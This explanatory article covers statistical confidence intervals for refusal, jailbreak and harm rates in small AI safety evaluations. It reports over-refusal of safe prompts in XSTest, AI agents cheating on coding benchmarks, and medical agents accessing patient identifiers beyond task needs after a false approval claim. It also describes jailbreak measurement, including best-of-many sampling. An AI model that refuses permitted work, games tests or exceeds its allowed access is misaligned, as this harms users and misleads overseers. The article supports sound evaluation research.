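# Coverage of confidence intervals for refusal, jailbreak and harm rates in small AI evaluations

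## What a 95% interval promises about a refusal or harm rate

AI developers and outside testers often measure a language model's safety by sending it prompts and counting certain kinds of responses. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. The attack success rate is the share of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training) that work. The harm rate is the share of answers that a grader (a person or another model) judges harmful. Testers measure each rate on a limited number of prompts, often tens or hundreds, so repeating the test with new prompts would give a somewhat different result. A 95% confidence interval puts a range around the measured rate to account for this variation.

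Many published results still come without confidence intervals. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) reports that 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers include any statistics. In proposed guidelines, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US standards agency NIST now ask testers to report intervals. But a 95% interval is only useful if intervals built the same way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

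### Three harmful answers in fifty

Suppose a tester sends 50 prompts to a model, collects one answer to each, and a grader marks 3 of the answers harmful. The measured harm rate is 3/50, or 6%. The tester wants to know the target rate, which is the proportion of harmful answers over the whole population of prompts from which these 50 came. Sampling error is the difference between the two rates that is due to chance in which prompts were drawn.

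The usual way to gauge that gap is the binomial model, in which the tester runs a fixed number *n* of independent trials and each trial has the same probability *p* of producing the event. The probability of exactly *k* events is then

$$P(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If the target rate is 6%, a test of 50 prompts yields exactly 3 harmful answers only 23% of the time. It yields none about 4.5% of the time and 6 or more about 8% of the time. Two testers using the same model and protocol could therefore report rates of 0% and 12%.

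A single trial has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the average of *n* independent trials has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of that is the standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically strays from the target rate. Nobody knows *p*, so the tester puts the measured rate p̂ in its place. The textbook interval, known as the Wald interval, then goes 1.96 standard errors either way:

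$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the normal curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. By the central limit theorem (CLT), the measured rate roughly follows such a curve when *n* is large. For 3 harmful answers in 50, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points and the interval runs from −0.6% to 12.6%. A negative harm rate is impossible, which suggests that the normal curve fits badly here. The formula works better with more data. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives an example with 300 cases in 2,000 texts, where the interval is 13.4% to 16.6%. The width shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many prompts.

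Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model) reports a harmless rate of 99.90% ± 0.15% on child-safety requests, a range that extends above 100%. It also reports an appropriate-response rate of 60% ± 14% in multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. The Wald formula would give a 14-point margin at 60% with about 47 independent trials. The card gives no margin for rates of exactly 0% or 100%, though a perfect score on a finite set of prompts also leaves some uncertainty.

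### Coverage belongs to the method

Coverage is the share of intervals that would contain the target rate if testers repeated the whole evaluation many times. Each repeat would use new prompts and produce a new count and a new interval, while the target rate stayed the same. The nominal level is the coverage the method is meant to have, here 95%.

So the 95% describes a procedure. The interval from −0.6% to 12.6% either contains the target rate or it doesn't, and the calculation doesn't give the probability that it does. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people commonly read the 95% as that probability. Saying "the rate has a 95% probability of lying in this range" requires a Bayesian credible interval, which needs a prior, an assumption about how plausible each rate was before the test. The two readings can differ greatly. If the grader had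 found no harmful answers among the 50, the Wald formula would have given an interval from 0% to 0%. It would be odd to call that range 95% likely to be right, since it is wrong unless the model never gives a harmful answer.

For a simple binomial evaluation, the exact coverage at a given target rate is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain that rate. With 50 prompts and a target rate of 2%, the Wald interval contains 2% when the number of harmful answers is between 1 and 5. It misses when there are none, which happens in 36% of evaluations, and when there are 6 or more, which is very rare. The coverage of this nominal 95% interval is therefore about 64%.

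Coverage depends on the true rate, which the tester is trying to find. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that this dependence is erratic. With 100 trials, the Wald interval has 95.2% coverage at a true rate of 10.6% and 91.1% at 10.7%. Coverage falls because six events in 100 trials give an interval that ends at 10.65%, which includes 10.6% but not 10.7%, and about 4% of samples have exactly six events. A larger sample doesn't reliably help. At a true rate of 20%, coverage is 94.6% with 30 trials and 92.8% with 98. At 0.5%, it rises to 94.5% with 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% with 592.

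When trials depend on one another, adding up the probabilities gets hard, so statisticians simulate instead. They choose a true rate, such as 2%, generate many data sets from it, and compute an interval from each. The share of intervals that contain 2% estimates the coverage. Anglin did this at chosen true proportions between 0.5 and 0.95, with samples of 10 to 250. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 trials), 80,000 in all. With 100 trials, the Wald interval's coverage was 92.5%.

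That 92.5% is an average over all the true rates drawn, which is probably the wrong measure for safety work. At a true rate of 2%, the exact coverage with 100 trials is 87%. A method could average 95% and still be unreliable for uncommon harms. For example, a method with 64% coverage at every true rate below 5% and 96.6% coverage everywhere else would average 95%, because only a twentieth of the range lies below 5%. The single-turn harm rates that Anthropic reports for child safety, self-harm and disordered eating are all below 5%. Arawjo reports worst-case coverage alongside a summary score for each method because the score can hide very poor coverage in some cases.

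### What the binomial model takes for granted

All of these coverage figures assume a binomial model, in which the number of trials is fixed in advance, the trials are independent, and every trial has the same probability of the outcome being counted. For the interval to describe the target rate, the grader must also score correctly and the trials must come from the population of interest. Safety evaluations can violate any of these conditions.

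A jailbreak tester often gets several tries at the same request. If the tester stops at the first success, chance decides the number of trials. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that changing the number and arrangement of tries reversed the ranking of two attacks. It can also be unclear what counts as one trial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, choosing each based on earlier replies, has run only one trial.

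A model's answers to similar prompts are not independent. AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests written by a language model. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions. A model that refuses one of those will probably refuse most of the others. The 24 answers then carry less information than 24 unrelated ones would, and an interval that ignores this is too narrow.

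Breaking a result down by type of prompt often casts doubt on the assumption of a single probability. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures how often a model refuses safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds. That year's GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 safe prompts, or 6.4%. Thirteen of the 16 refusals came from the 25 prompts about the privacy of fictional characters, and seven of the ten prompt types drew none. Unequal probabilities don't necessarily make an interval too narrow, however. If the design fixes the number of prompts of each type, the total count varies less between evaluations than the binomial model predicts, so the interval is wider than it needs to be.

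Scoring errors can outweigh every other source of error. In one experiment, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* repeated unchanged requests and found an apparent success rate of 100% with a check that looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when the language model Qwen3 graded the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. Souly and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared a search for refusal phrases with human labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the search scored answers 0.48 too high on average. With such a grader, adding more prompts narrows the interval around the wrong rate.

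A benchmark run with no harmful answers places no upper limit on the harm rate in deployment unless something links the test prompts to the prompts the deployed model will receive. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure based on word frequencies, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

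### How many prompts safety tests use

The best-known public sets have a few hundred prompts each. The table gives their sizes and the Wald margin a tester would report if 20% of the answers counted as refusals, jailbreaks or harms.

| Set of prompts | Prompts | Wald margin at a measured rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | ± 3.4 points |
| HarmBench | 400 | ± 3.9 points |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | ± 4.4 points |
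| XSTest, safe prompts | 250 | ± 5.0 points |
| A StrongREJECT category with 50 prompts | 50 | ± 11.1 points |
| One XSTest prompt type | 25 | ± 15.7 points |

The HarmBench figure comes from Kaur; *HarmBench* (2024) itself lists 510 distinct behaviours, including multimodal ones. Researchers sometimes run only part of a set. The main HarmBench evaluation in *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) uses 100 prompts, with three generated answers to each. Developers' private tests can be similar in size. Anthropic's single-turn election test has 300 prompts that violate its usage policy and 300 benign ones.

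These sets are small largely because good prompts and good labels take a lot of work. Röttger and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand, and two annotators read every response. Souly and colleagues checked that each StrongREJECT prompt was distinct from the rest, that leading models refused it, and that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. They also spent a $2,500 budget on hiring people to label responses, which got them 1,361 labelled data points.

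Subcategories are smaller still because designers split a limited total across every kind of behaviour they want to cover. StrongREJECT has six categories with at least 50 prompts in each, and XSTest has ten types of safe prompt with 25 in each. Splitting a set into ten equal parts makes each part's margin of error about three times as wide as the whole set's, at the same measured rate. Pooling the parts doesn't help someone who wants the rate for one kind of harm. Bowyer and colleagues argue that results from different subtasks are not draws from a single distribution, so each subtask needs its own analysis with its own, smaller *n*. GPT-4 refused 52% of the 25 XSTest prompts about the privacy of fictional characters, which gives a Wald interval of 32% to 72%.

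## Deciding which rate is being estimated

GPT-4 refused 13 of 25 questions about the privacy of fictional characters. That result could be evidence about how often GPT-4 refuses those 25 questions, or how often it refuses questions of that kind, whoever writes them. Someone worried about overcautious models in general would want a broader rate. An interval can contain one of these rates 95% of the time and another far less often, so its coverage is undefined until the tester specifies the rate.

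Suppose, as an extreme case, that every response to a jailbreak prompt has a 5% chance of being harmful, independently of the others. A tester sends each of 100 prompts ten times and counts the prompts that produce at least one harmful response. The expected share is 40%, and a typical Wald interval runs from about 30% to 50%. Intervals built this way contain the rate per prompt about 95% of the time, but they almost never contain the 5% rate per response.

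*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that the tester has to define beforehand. The definition must cover what counts as success, which population the harmful requests come from, what the attacker knows and can do, and how the results of single tries combine into a result for each request. Kaur makes a similar point about harm rates, which can change with the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule or the sampling protocol even when the model stays the same.

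### Responses, prompts and campaigns

If one try at a prompt succeeds with probability *p*, and tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With *p* = 5% and *k* = 10, this is 40%. With enough tries, even a small *p* makes at least one success nearly certain. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 89% for their own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 31% for a rival attack. Their attack sampled 392 responses to each prompt and kept the most promising one, while the rival got a single response. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try would produce at least one success in 392 tries 98% of the time. The two percentages estimate different quantities, so narrower confidence intervals wouldn't make them comparable.

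Converting one rate into the other is also risky, because the formula applies to one prompt at a time. Suppose the average chance of success per response is 5%. If every prompt has that same chance, about 40% of prompts will yield at least one success in ten tries. If one prompt in twenty always works and the rest never do, only 5% will.

Real models show the same effect. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 models, drawing 49 responses per prompt under each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate per response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls the randomness of word choice), but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it from almost zero to slightly above zero for others, making at least one success in 49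 tries more likely for those prompts. In a second experiment, they sent 160 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. Chu and colleagues, who wrote those requests, had reported 31% with one response each. Their best jailbreak reached 88% on this model, close to the 83% from repeated sampling alone, so much of its apparent strength may come from the number of tries, although the two studies used different graders.

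A third unit is the campaign, a whole attempt by a person or program to get a harmful answer, often over many messages. Suppose a team runs ten campaigns of 30 messages, and three of them each produce one harmful answer. The rate is 1% per response and 30% per campaign. With ten trials, the exact binomial interval for the campaign rate runs from 7% to 65%. A binomial interval for the rate per response would be wrong, because responses within a campaign depend on one another. The campaign rate also applies only to campaigns of that length by attackers of that skill.

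A handful of campaigns can still be strong evidence. Kaur imagines a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against a model of elevated risk and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign then favours the acceptable model as strongly as about 4,400 harmless answers on a benchmark where the two models' harm rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and in practice testers would need a way to estimate them. When red teaming is done only to find out whether a failure is possible, it needs no target rate, and an interval adds nothing.

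### Four flagged prompts out of 328

Anthropic's 2023 test of Claude 2 shows why the choice of unit matters. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reports that the company sent the model 328 harmful prompts, including some common jailbreaks, and judged its response harmful in four cases, or 1.2% of prompts. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. It estimates the rate per prompt, assuming the prompts are independent draws from some larger population.

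If each prompt got one answer, the rate per response is also 1.2%. If each prompt instead got five answers, and the testers flagged a prompt when any of the five was harmful, the four flagged prompts could contain from 4 to 20 harmful responses out of 1,640. The measured rate per response could then be anything from 0.24% to 1.22%. Assuming that the five answers are independent and that every prompt has the same chance of a harmful answer would give an estimate near the bottom of that range. The measured rate would probably be higher than that estimate, because a model that complies with a request once will probably comply with it again.

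Computing an exact interval from 4 out of 1,640 would be worse. The interval, 0.07% to 0.62%, looks precise, but it would exclude the measured rate if all five answers to each flagged prompt were harmful. Testers can avoid this problem by publishing every response's score with its prompt.

### A fixed list of prompts and the population behind it

After choosing the unit, evaluators still have to decide which prompts the rate describes. A company that runs the same 50 prompts on every new version of a model may only want the average rate on those 50. Sampling error then comes entirely from the randomness of the model's answers.

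Let *pᵢ* be the chance that prompt *i* draws a harmful answer, and let p̄ be the average of these chances over the *n* prompts on the list. With one independent answer per prompt, the variances of the answers add up, so the number of harmful answers *X* has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)=n\bar p-\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i^2.$$

The average of the squares *pᵢ*² equals p̄² plus the variance of the *pᵢ* across the list. Substituting gives

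$$\mathrm{Var}(X)=n\left[\bar p(1-\bar p)-\mathrm{Var}(p_i)\right].$$

The binomial model has only the first term, so it overstates the variance unless all prompts are equally risky. Statisticians call counts that vary less than the binomial model predicts underdispersed. Suppose 45 of 50 prompts have a 1% chance of a harmful answer and the other 5 have a 51% chance, for an average of 6%. The binomial standard error is 3.4 percentage points and the true one is 2.6, so a binomial interval for this list is nearly 30% wider than it needs to be. If a model always gives a harmful answer to some prompts and never to the others, every run produces the same count and there is no sampling error.

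A tester with only one answer per prompt can't use this, because one answer isn't enough to tell whether a prompt's chance is 51% or 100%. Estimating the variance of the *pᵢ* requires repeated answers to the same prompts. Without them, the binomial standard error is a safe choice for a fixed list.

If the tester instead wants the rate over a large population of prompts, and drew these 50 from it independently at random, the binomial standard error is correct. Each new test would use new prompts, some riskier than others, and this variation adds back exactly the variance that the formula subtracts. The count is therefore binomial, however much the prompts differ in risk.

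Estimating a rate is harder when prompts come in groups, like AdvBench's 24 requests for bomb-making instructions, and the tester wants the result to hold for new groups. Twenty-five prompts on one topic give a lot of information about that topic but little about others. On XSTest, for example, 13 of GPT-4's refusals came from one type of prompt, 2 from another and 1 from a third. The table shows how much the standard error of its 6.4% refusal rate depends on what would change if the test were repeated.

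| What a repeat of the test would change | Estimated standard error |
|---|---|
| Only GPT-4's answers to the same 250 prompts | between 0 and 1.2 points |
| The prompts, with 25 of each of the same ten types | 1.2 points |
| The prompts, drawn independently from a population with the same mix of types | 1.5 points |
| The types as well as the prompts | 5.1 points |

The last figure is rough because it comes from the spread of refusal rates across only ten types. It also treats those types as a random sample of the topics that might trigger needless refusals, whereas the XSTest team chose them deliberately. Even so, a binomial interval of 6.4% ± 3 points would be somewhat too wide for the same ten types and far too narrow for new ones. Design-effect corrections, covered later, address the interval being too narrow for new types.

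### Why an evaluation of medical agents had design effects below one

A design effect is the actual variance of an estimated rate divided by the variance it would have under independent sampling. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) found design effects from 0.28 to 0.88, although people usually expect grouped trials to push the value above one.

Lee and colleagues tested whether medical AI agents look up patients' names, addresses and other identifiers for clinical tasks that don't need them. They ran each model on the records of 100 synthetic patients, using the same five tasks, seven ways of framing the request and three levels of privacy instruction for every patient. This made 105 trials per patient and 10,500 per model. They computed their confidence intervals by resampling patients 2,000 times, keeping each patient's trials together.

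The rate of unnecessary lookups depended heavily on the framing. For the three models tested most fully, a false claim that someone had already approved all tool use led to unnecessary lookups in 43% to 76% of trials, compared with 0.3% to 1.3% for a direct request. A binomial model treats these differences as random variation, but every patient got the same mix of framings, so the differences couldn't make one patient's total higher than another's. The patients themselves varied little, and the variance of the overall rate was below the binomial value, for the same reason as on a fixed list of unequal prompts.

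DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall lookup rate was 24.4%, with an interval of 23.9% to 24.8%. A Wald interval from 10,500 independent trials would be 23.6% to 25.2%. The narrower interval is appropriate for new patients of the same kind with the same tasks and framings. It doesn't allow for new framings, and Lee and colleagues state that their intervals reflect only the sample of patients. The false-approval framing is one of seven with equal weight, and replacing it with a framing that works no better than a direct request would lower a model's overall rate by roughly 6 to 11 points, many times the half-point margin. The team also reworded each framing in four other ways, which tests whether the results depend on exact phrasing but adds no new kinds of attack.

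### Sampling from a closed benchmark

Sometimes the population is a finite list. A tester who can't run all of a 400-prompt benchmark may run 100 prompts picked at random and want the rate for the full 400. The usual formulas assume an unlimited number of prompts, so they overstate the error here, where the tester has already run a quarter of the population.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, use the standard remedy in a method for checking whether models do better on published benchmark questions than on fresh rewordings of them. If the tester draws *n* of *N* items without replacement and the scores have sample variance *s*², the estimated variance of the average is

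$$\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{s^2}{n}.$$

The factor in brackets is the finite-population correction. For 100 prompts out of 400 it is 0.75, which makes the interval 13% narrower. At a measured rate of 20%, the Wald margin falls from 7.8 to 6.8 percentage points. For 25 prompts out of 400, the interval is only 3% narrower. When the tester runs every item, the factor is zero and no item-sampling error remains.

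Used this way, the correction treats each prompt's score as fixed, which is reasonable if the model gives the same answer every time. If answers vary and the target is the average chance over the benchmark, the correction should shrink only the part of the variance that comes from picking prompts. With one answer per prompt and a large benchmark, the variance of the measured rate is then approximately

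$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\bar p(1-\bar p)-\frac{n}{N}\mathrm{Var}(p_i)\right],$$

where p̄ and Var(*pᵢ*) now refer to the whole benchmark. When *n* is a tiny part of *N* this is the binomial variance, and when *n* equals *N* it is the variance for a fixed list. Applying the full correction to a model with random answers would make the interval too narrow. A tester who ran all 400 prompts once would report no uncertainty at all, although a second run would give a different count.

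The correction doesn't make the normal approximation reliable in small samples either. Opoku and Banahene simulated audits of a 2,400-item population and found coverage between 94.7% and 95.2% with samples of 120 to 1,200 items. In a 1,000-item population with sparse scores, coverage was 91.3% with samples of 50 items and 94.7% with samples of 200. The scores were differences in accuracy, so these percentages don't apply directly to harm rates, but uncommon harms also produce sparse scores.

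### From test prompts to deployment

The tester could sample from all the populations discussed so far. Most readers of a safety report, however, care about the requests a deployed model will receive. Kaur lists a match between test inputs and deployment as a requirement separate from sample size.

An evaluation can estimate a different rate from the one intended because of the content of its prompts. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI providers, and models complied with 80% to 94% of the requests in some categories without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven, and clearly not in two. A well-built confidence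 interval could cover the rate at which models answer prompts like these, but it wouldn't describe how often they help with prohibited requests.

*Claude 2*, Anthropic's July 2023 announcement of the model, described the company's internal test as using a "large representative set of harmful prompts". A set of prompts can represent what red-teamers try, what malicious users send, or the range of harms a policy covers, and the harm rates for these three sets may differ widely. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of jailbreaks and 0.1% of plain harmful requests. A test with equal numbers of each estimates a rate of about 5%. If one in a thousand harmful requests in actual use is a jailbreak, the rate among those harmful requests is 0.11%.

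A tester who knows the mix of requests in deployment can reweight the results to match it, provided that the test includes every kind of request and that the prompts of each kind resemble the real ones. If the test leaves out kinds of request that make up 2% of deployed traffic, an upper limit of 1% on the tested kinds is compatible with an overall harm rate of almost 3%, because every answer in the untested 2% could be harmful. Adding prompts of the kinds already tested can lower the 1% limit but can't reduce the share of traffic that is untested.

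## Choosing an interval when trials are independent

When a tester draws prompts independently from the population of interest and scores one answer to each, the number of harmful answers is binomial. The tester then needs a formula to turn this count into an interval. The Wald formula does badly at low rates because it computes the standard error from the measured rate. A sample with unusually few harmful answers gives a low estimate and a small standard error, so the interval is narrowest when the estimate is too low.

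The alternatives avoid this in different ways. In the formulas below, *x* is the number of events (refusals, jailbreaks or harmful answers) in *n* trials, *z* is 1.96, and all intervals are 95% intervals. The alternatives all treat events and non-events alike, so the interval for *n* events is the mirror image of the interval for zero events.

### Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, is the set of all rates that a score test doesn't reject. For each candidate rate *p*, the tester checks whether the measured rate p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, and computes the standard error from *p* itself:

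$$|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The Wald interval has p̂(1 − p̂) under the root instead. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in *p*, and its solution is

$$\frac{x+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{x(n-x)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}.$$

Since *z*² is about 3.84, the centre of the interval is the rate the tester would get after adding roughly four imaginary trials, half of them events. For 3 harmful answers in 50, the observed rate is 6%, but the centre is 9.1% and the interval runs from 2.1% to 16.2%. With no events, the interval runs from 0 to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), which is 7.1% for 50 trials. The interval never goes below 0% or above 100%.

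In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) use Wilson intervals for the share of passed coding tasks on which an AI agent had cheated. On one benchmark they confirmed cheating on 4 of 36 tasks for Claude Fable 5.1 and on none of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. The Wilson intervals are 4.4% to 25.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0% to 3.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The Wald formula would give 0.8% to 21.4% and 0% to 0%, respectively.

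Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is better than “exact” for interval estimation of binomial proportions*, proposed a shortcut for teaching and everyday use: add two events and two non-events to the data, then apply the Wald formula. The general version adds *z*² trials:

$$\tilde n=n+z^2,\qquad \tilde p=\frac{x+z^2/2}{\tilde n},\qquad \tilde p\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\tilde p(1-\tilde p)}{\tilde n}}.$$

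This interval has the same centre as the Wilson interval and is never narrower, but it can extend below zero. For no events in 50 trials, the formula gives −1.4% to 8.5%, and testers cut off the negative part.

### The Clopper–Pearson interval

Clopper and Pearson's method, from 1934, uses binomial probabilities directly, without a normal curve. The lower limit *p*<sub>L</sub> is the rate at which *x* or more events would have a probability of exactly 2.5%. The upper limit *p*<sub>U</sub> is the rate at which *x* or fewer would:

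$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k}=0.025.$$

Software solves these equations with the beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two shape parameters. The lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of Beta(*x*, *n* − *x* + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x*). With no events, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025<sup>1/*n*</sup>, again 7.1% for 50 trials.

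The construction guarantees at least 95% coverage. The interval lies entirely above the true rate only when the count is so high that, at the true rate, the probability of a count that high or higher is below 2.5%. All such counts together therefore have a probability below 2.5%. The same argument applies to counts that are too low, so the interval misses the true rate at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call the interval "exact" because it uses exact binomial probabilities, but its coverage is usually above 95%.

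### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution for the true rate. If the prior is Beta(*a*, *b*), then after *x* events in *n* trials the updated distribution, or posterior, is Beta(*x* + *a*, *n* − *x* + *b*). The usual 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the posterior. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, has *a* = *b* = 1. The Jeffreys prior has *a* = *b* = ½ and puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%.

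The uniform-prior interval takes both limits from Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x* + 1). Clopper–Pearson also uses beta distributions, but it subtracts one from the first parameter for the lower limit and one from the second for the upper limit, which moves the limits further apart. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) notes that Jeffreys intervals also always lie inside Clopper–Pearson intervals.

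With no events in *n* trials, the uniform-prior interval runs from 1 − 0.975<sup>1/(*n*+1)</sup> to 1 − 0.025<sup>1/(*n*+1)</sup>, or 0.05% to 7.0% for 50 trials. The Jeffreys interval has no such simple formula, but for 50 trials it runs from 0.001% to 4.9%. Both lower limits are above zero, so a tester may prefer to set the lower limit to zero when no events occur.

### The percentile bootstrap

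To bootstrap a rate, the tester draws *n* scores at random with replacement from the *n* observed scores and records the resample's rate. After thousands of repeats, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded rates form the interval. For a simple rate the simulation is unnecessary, because the number of events in a resample is binomial with *n* trials and probability p̂. The bootstrap therefore relies on the measured rate in the same way as the Wald interval and fails in the same cases.

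If the test found no events, every bootstrap resample also has none, so the bootstrap interval is 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues saw both bootstrap and Wald intervals shrink to zero width on 15 competition mathematics problems. Anglin proposes adding one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event before resampling. With no events in 50 trials, this gives an interval of 0% to 5.8%.

| Interval | 0 events in 50 | 3 events in 50 | 50 events in 50 |
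|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −0.6% to 12.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 14% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.1% | 2.1% to 16.2% | 92.9% to 100% |
| Agresti–Coull, cut off at 0% and 100% | 0% to 8.5% | 1.4% to 16.8% | 91.5% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 7.1% | 1.3% to 16.5% | 92.9% to 100% |
| Jeffreys | 0.001% to 4.9% | 1.7% to 15.2% | 95.1% to 99.999% |
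| Uniform prior | 0.05% to 7.0% | 2.2% to 16.2% | 93.0% to 99.95% |

### Fifty trials at a true rate of 2%

In the earlier calculation for 50 trials and a true harm rate of 2%, the Wald interval had a coverage of about 64%. The next table extends that calculation to the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals.

| Harmful answers | Probability | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
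| 0 | 36.42% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 1 | 37.16% | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.05% to 10.6% |
| 2 | 18.58% | −1.4% to 9.4% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0.5% to 13.7% |
| 3 | 6.07% | −0.6% to 12.6% | 2.1% to 16.2% | 1.3% to 16.5% |
| 4 | 1.45% | 0.5% to 15.5% | 3.2% to 18.8% | 2.2% to 19.2% |
| 5 | 0.27% | 1.7% to 18.3% | 4.3% to 21.4% | 3.3% to 21.8% |
| 6 | 0.04% | 3.0% to 21.0% | 5.6% to 23.8% | 4.5% to 24.3% |

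The Wald interval contains 2% for counts of 1 to 5, and the probabilities of those counts add up to its 64% coverage (37.16% + 18.58% + 6.07% + 1.45% + 0.27%). The Wilson interval contains 2% for counts of 0 to 2, which gives 92% coverage. At a count of 3, its lower limit is 2.06%, just too high to include 2%. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains 2% for counts of 0 to 3, which gives 98% coverage.

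Each of the other intervals contains 2% for the same counts as one of these three. Agresti–Coull and Jeffreys match Clopper–Pearson, the uniform-prior interval matches Wilson, and the bootstrap matches Wald if we treat an interval that ends exactly at 2% as containing it.

The Wald and Wilson intervals also tend to miss in opposite directions. Nearly all of Wald's misses come from tests with no harmful answers, where the interval contains only zero. Wilson misses only when there are three or more harmful answers, and its interval then lies entirely above the true rate. A safety team would probably rather overestimate the harm rate than underestimate it.

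### Why coverage jumps

Fifty trials can produce only 51 different counts, and so only 51 different intervals. If *I<sub>x</sub>* is the interval for *x* events, the coverage at a true rate *p* is

$$C(p)=\sum_{x:\,p\in I_x}\binom{n}{x}p^x(1-p)^{n-x}.$$

Each probability in the sum changes smoothly with *p*, but a whole term enters or leaves the sum when *p* crosses an endpoint of one of the intervals. In the example, the lower end of the Wilson interval for three harmful answers is 2.06%. Raising the true rate from 2.0% to 2.1% therefore adds the probability of three harmful answers to the sum, and the Wilson interval's coverage rises from 92.2% to 97.9%.

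Coverage can also jump when the number of trials changes, because the interval's endpoints move. At a true rate of 2%, Wilson's coverage is 91.8% with 51 trials and 98.0% with 52. The extra trial adds almost no information, but it moves the lower limit for three events from just above 2% to just below it, so that interval now includes the true rate.

Brown and colleagues point out that no method can avoid these jumps without adding randomness to the interval. They name skewness as a second source of error, because at low rates the binomial distribution has a long upper tail that a symmetric normal curve can't match. Discreteness is the larger problem for a two-sided interval, though skewness can be the larger one for a single upper or lower limit.

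The Wilson interval's coverage is lowest at very low true rates. With 50 trials and one event, its lower limit is 0.354%. If the true rate is 0.35%, the interval contains it only when there are no events, so coverage is 84%. If the true rate is 0.36%, the interval also contains it when there is one event, and coverage is 98.6%. Brown and colleagues describe such downward spikes near 0% and 100% as disturbing, and examine modified Wilson and Jeffreys intervals that remove them.

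Simulations on a grid of rates can easily miss this dip. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) estimated coverage at every whole-number percentage from 1% to 99%, for every sample size from 1 to 100. With 18 or more trials, the dip lies below 1%, outside the grid.

### Three simulation studies

Bowyer and colleagues, Anglin, and Arawjo all simulated evaluations with independent trials, but they chose the true rates differently, which explains much of the difference in their results.

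Bowyer and colleagues drew true rates uniformly and compared the Wald interval, a bootstrap with 10,000 resamples, the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. Wald coverage was 92.5% at 100 trials, and with fewer trials both Wald and bootstrap coverage fell well below the nominal level. Coverage of the Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the nominal level at every sample size, while Clopper–Pearson coverage was above it.

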